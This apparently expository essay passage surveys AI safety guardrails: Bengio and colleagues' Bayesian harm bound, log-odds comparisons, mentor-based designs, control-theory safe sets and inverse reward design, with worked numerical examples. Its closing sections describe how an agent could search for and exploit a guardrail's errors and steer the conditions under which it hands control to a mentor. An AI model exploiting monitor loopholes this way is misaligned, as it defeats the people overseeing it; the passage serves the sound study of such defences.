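Planning for the worst case combines judgments about harm and reward. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) separate them by leaving the agent as it is and adding a *guardrail*, which blocks an action if its probability of harm is too high. They compare the guardrail to a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, exactly one of which is true. The average of the members' forecasts may be too low if the correct member is in the minority. The highest forecast can't be too low, but using it would let one alarmist member block every action.

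Their compromise uses only the plausible theories. The guardrail ranks theories by their probability given the data and keeps each theory whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm forecast among the kept theories. The table shows an invented example for one proposed action.

| Theory | Probability | Share of the running total | Forecast chance of harm |
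|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 90% |

The average forecast is 3.8%, so a guardrail that blocks actions when the average exceeds 10% allows this one. With $\alpha=0.05$, a guardrail that uses the bound keeps the first three theories and blocks the action because the bound is 20%. With $\alpha=0.1$, it keeps only two theories and allows the action. With $\alpha=0.01$, the bound is 90%.

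Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound is never too low for any action. This holds even when the agent's own choices affect the data. They tested the guardrail on a game with ten actions and at most 25 steps. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average rewards, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion.

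All 1,024 possible lists were equally likely, so 95% confidence would require $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward, while with $\alpha$ close to 1 it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as the average forecast, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The bound was usually too low for actions that really had a 50% chance of exploding when $\alpha$ was large.

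Even a guardrail given the true theory often failed when it allowed a 10% risk of explosion per step, because 25 steps at that risk have a 93% chance of an explosion. A limit on each action's risk therefore has to depend on the number of actions.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a system that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language. Its guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining by taking the difference in their *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of harm and the probability of no harm. For example, one operation has a 40% risk of death for a patient who has a 50% risk without it, and another has a 1% risk for a patient who has a 0.01% risk without it. A fixed limit of 5% blocks the first operation and allows the second. The difference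 in log-odds is −0.4 for the first and 4.6 for the second, so a limit between those values allows the first and blocks the second.

The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The guarantee is relative to what the data and the prior support rather than to the true world, and the paper excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data, so the theorem does not address harms that the data fail to reveal. The design is also incomplete, because the paper lists requirements for preparing the training data but gives no algorithm for doing so.

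### Where the assumptions can fail

These guarantees all require the truth, or something close to it, to be among the possibilities the system considers. Cohen and Hutter can meet this condition by including every world model that a computer program could express. Practical systems consider far fewer possibilities. If none of a hospital's theories includes an interaction between two drugs, even the most pessimistic theory gives the combination a low probability of harm. In the lava example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no reward in their set would represent what Alice wants.

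Bengio and colleagues observe that when the data are independent and the set contains no true theory, the probabilities settle on the theories that predict the observations best. But a theory can predict everyday observations well and still be wrong about a harm that never occurred in them. Adding more theories helps, but each one may also raise a false alarm that data without harms cannot refute. In their 2024 paper, they describe limiting this excess caution as an open problem and suggest a mentor as a possible remedy.

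The mentor has to be competent and available. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general any algorithm either keeps consulting its mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard online setting, their algorithm needs help less and less often and its performance approaches the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter's assumption that the mentor's policy has a positive prior probability plays a similar role.

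Mentors in these designs only have to avoid causing a disaster, which is easier than vetoing dangerous plans they may not understand. But an agent can change the situation in which it hands over control. In the coin example, an outside observer rarely becomes 99% certain that the choices favor heads if a fair coin makes them, but Cohen and Hutter show that this is bound to happen once the agent is making most of the choices. Their safety theorem then implies that, if the agent is pessimistic enough, the mentor probably makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. Similarly, a doctor who would never have caused a crisis alone might take over a patient whom the agent has already brought close to one.

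Each method also needs a safe default. In the energy grid example, inaction is safe because people keep running the grid as before if the coding agent does nothing. Other systems can reach a state with no safe action. A car that travels at 30 meters per second and brakes at 6 meters per second squared needs 75 meters to stop. If the guardrail detects an obstacle 60 meters ahead, braking alone won't stop the car in time.

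*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the control-theory treatment of this problem to AI agents. Its *safe set* contains every state from which some sequence of actions maintains safety, and a guardrail can guarantee safety only if the agent starts inside this set. Let $\ell(z)$ be the safety margin in state $z$, which is negative when the state is a failure. The best margin the agent can maintain from $z$ onward satisfies

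$$V(z)=\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

where $z'$ is the state after action $a$. The safe set contains the states where $V$ is not negative, and the guardrail has to intervene before an action leads out of it. For the car, $V$ becomes negative 75 meters from the obstacle, while the car is still undamaged. Calculating $V$ requires a model of how failures develop, so it doesn't reveal a kind of failure that the model leaves out.

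Inverse reward design needs a default too, because a worst-case rule depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. If a designer shifts the scale so that one action always scores zero, the robot chooses that action unless another action is better under every plausible reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points for zero. Fixing the value of the starting state at zero makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. The average terrain from training worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

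Exact computation is feasible only for the smallest problems. Cohen and Hutter's agent is tractable only for very simple sets of world models. Inverse reward design has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers. The bound from Bengio and colleagues requires a search through theories every time the agent proposes an action. They suggest training neural networks to approximate the probabilities, but the guarantees don't cover the networks' errors.

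An agent can find those errors by searching. If a guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous action in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that proposes a thousand dangerous actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit such loopholes. Blocking the agent after a few rejections would limit the search, but it would also stop an agent that was looking for a safe plan.
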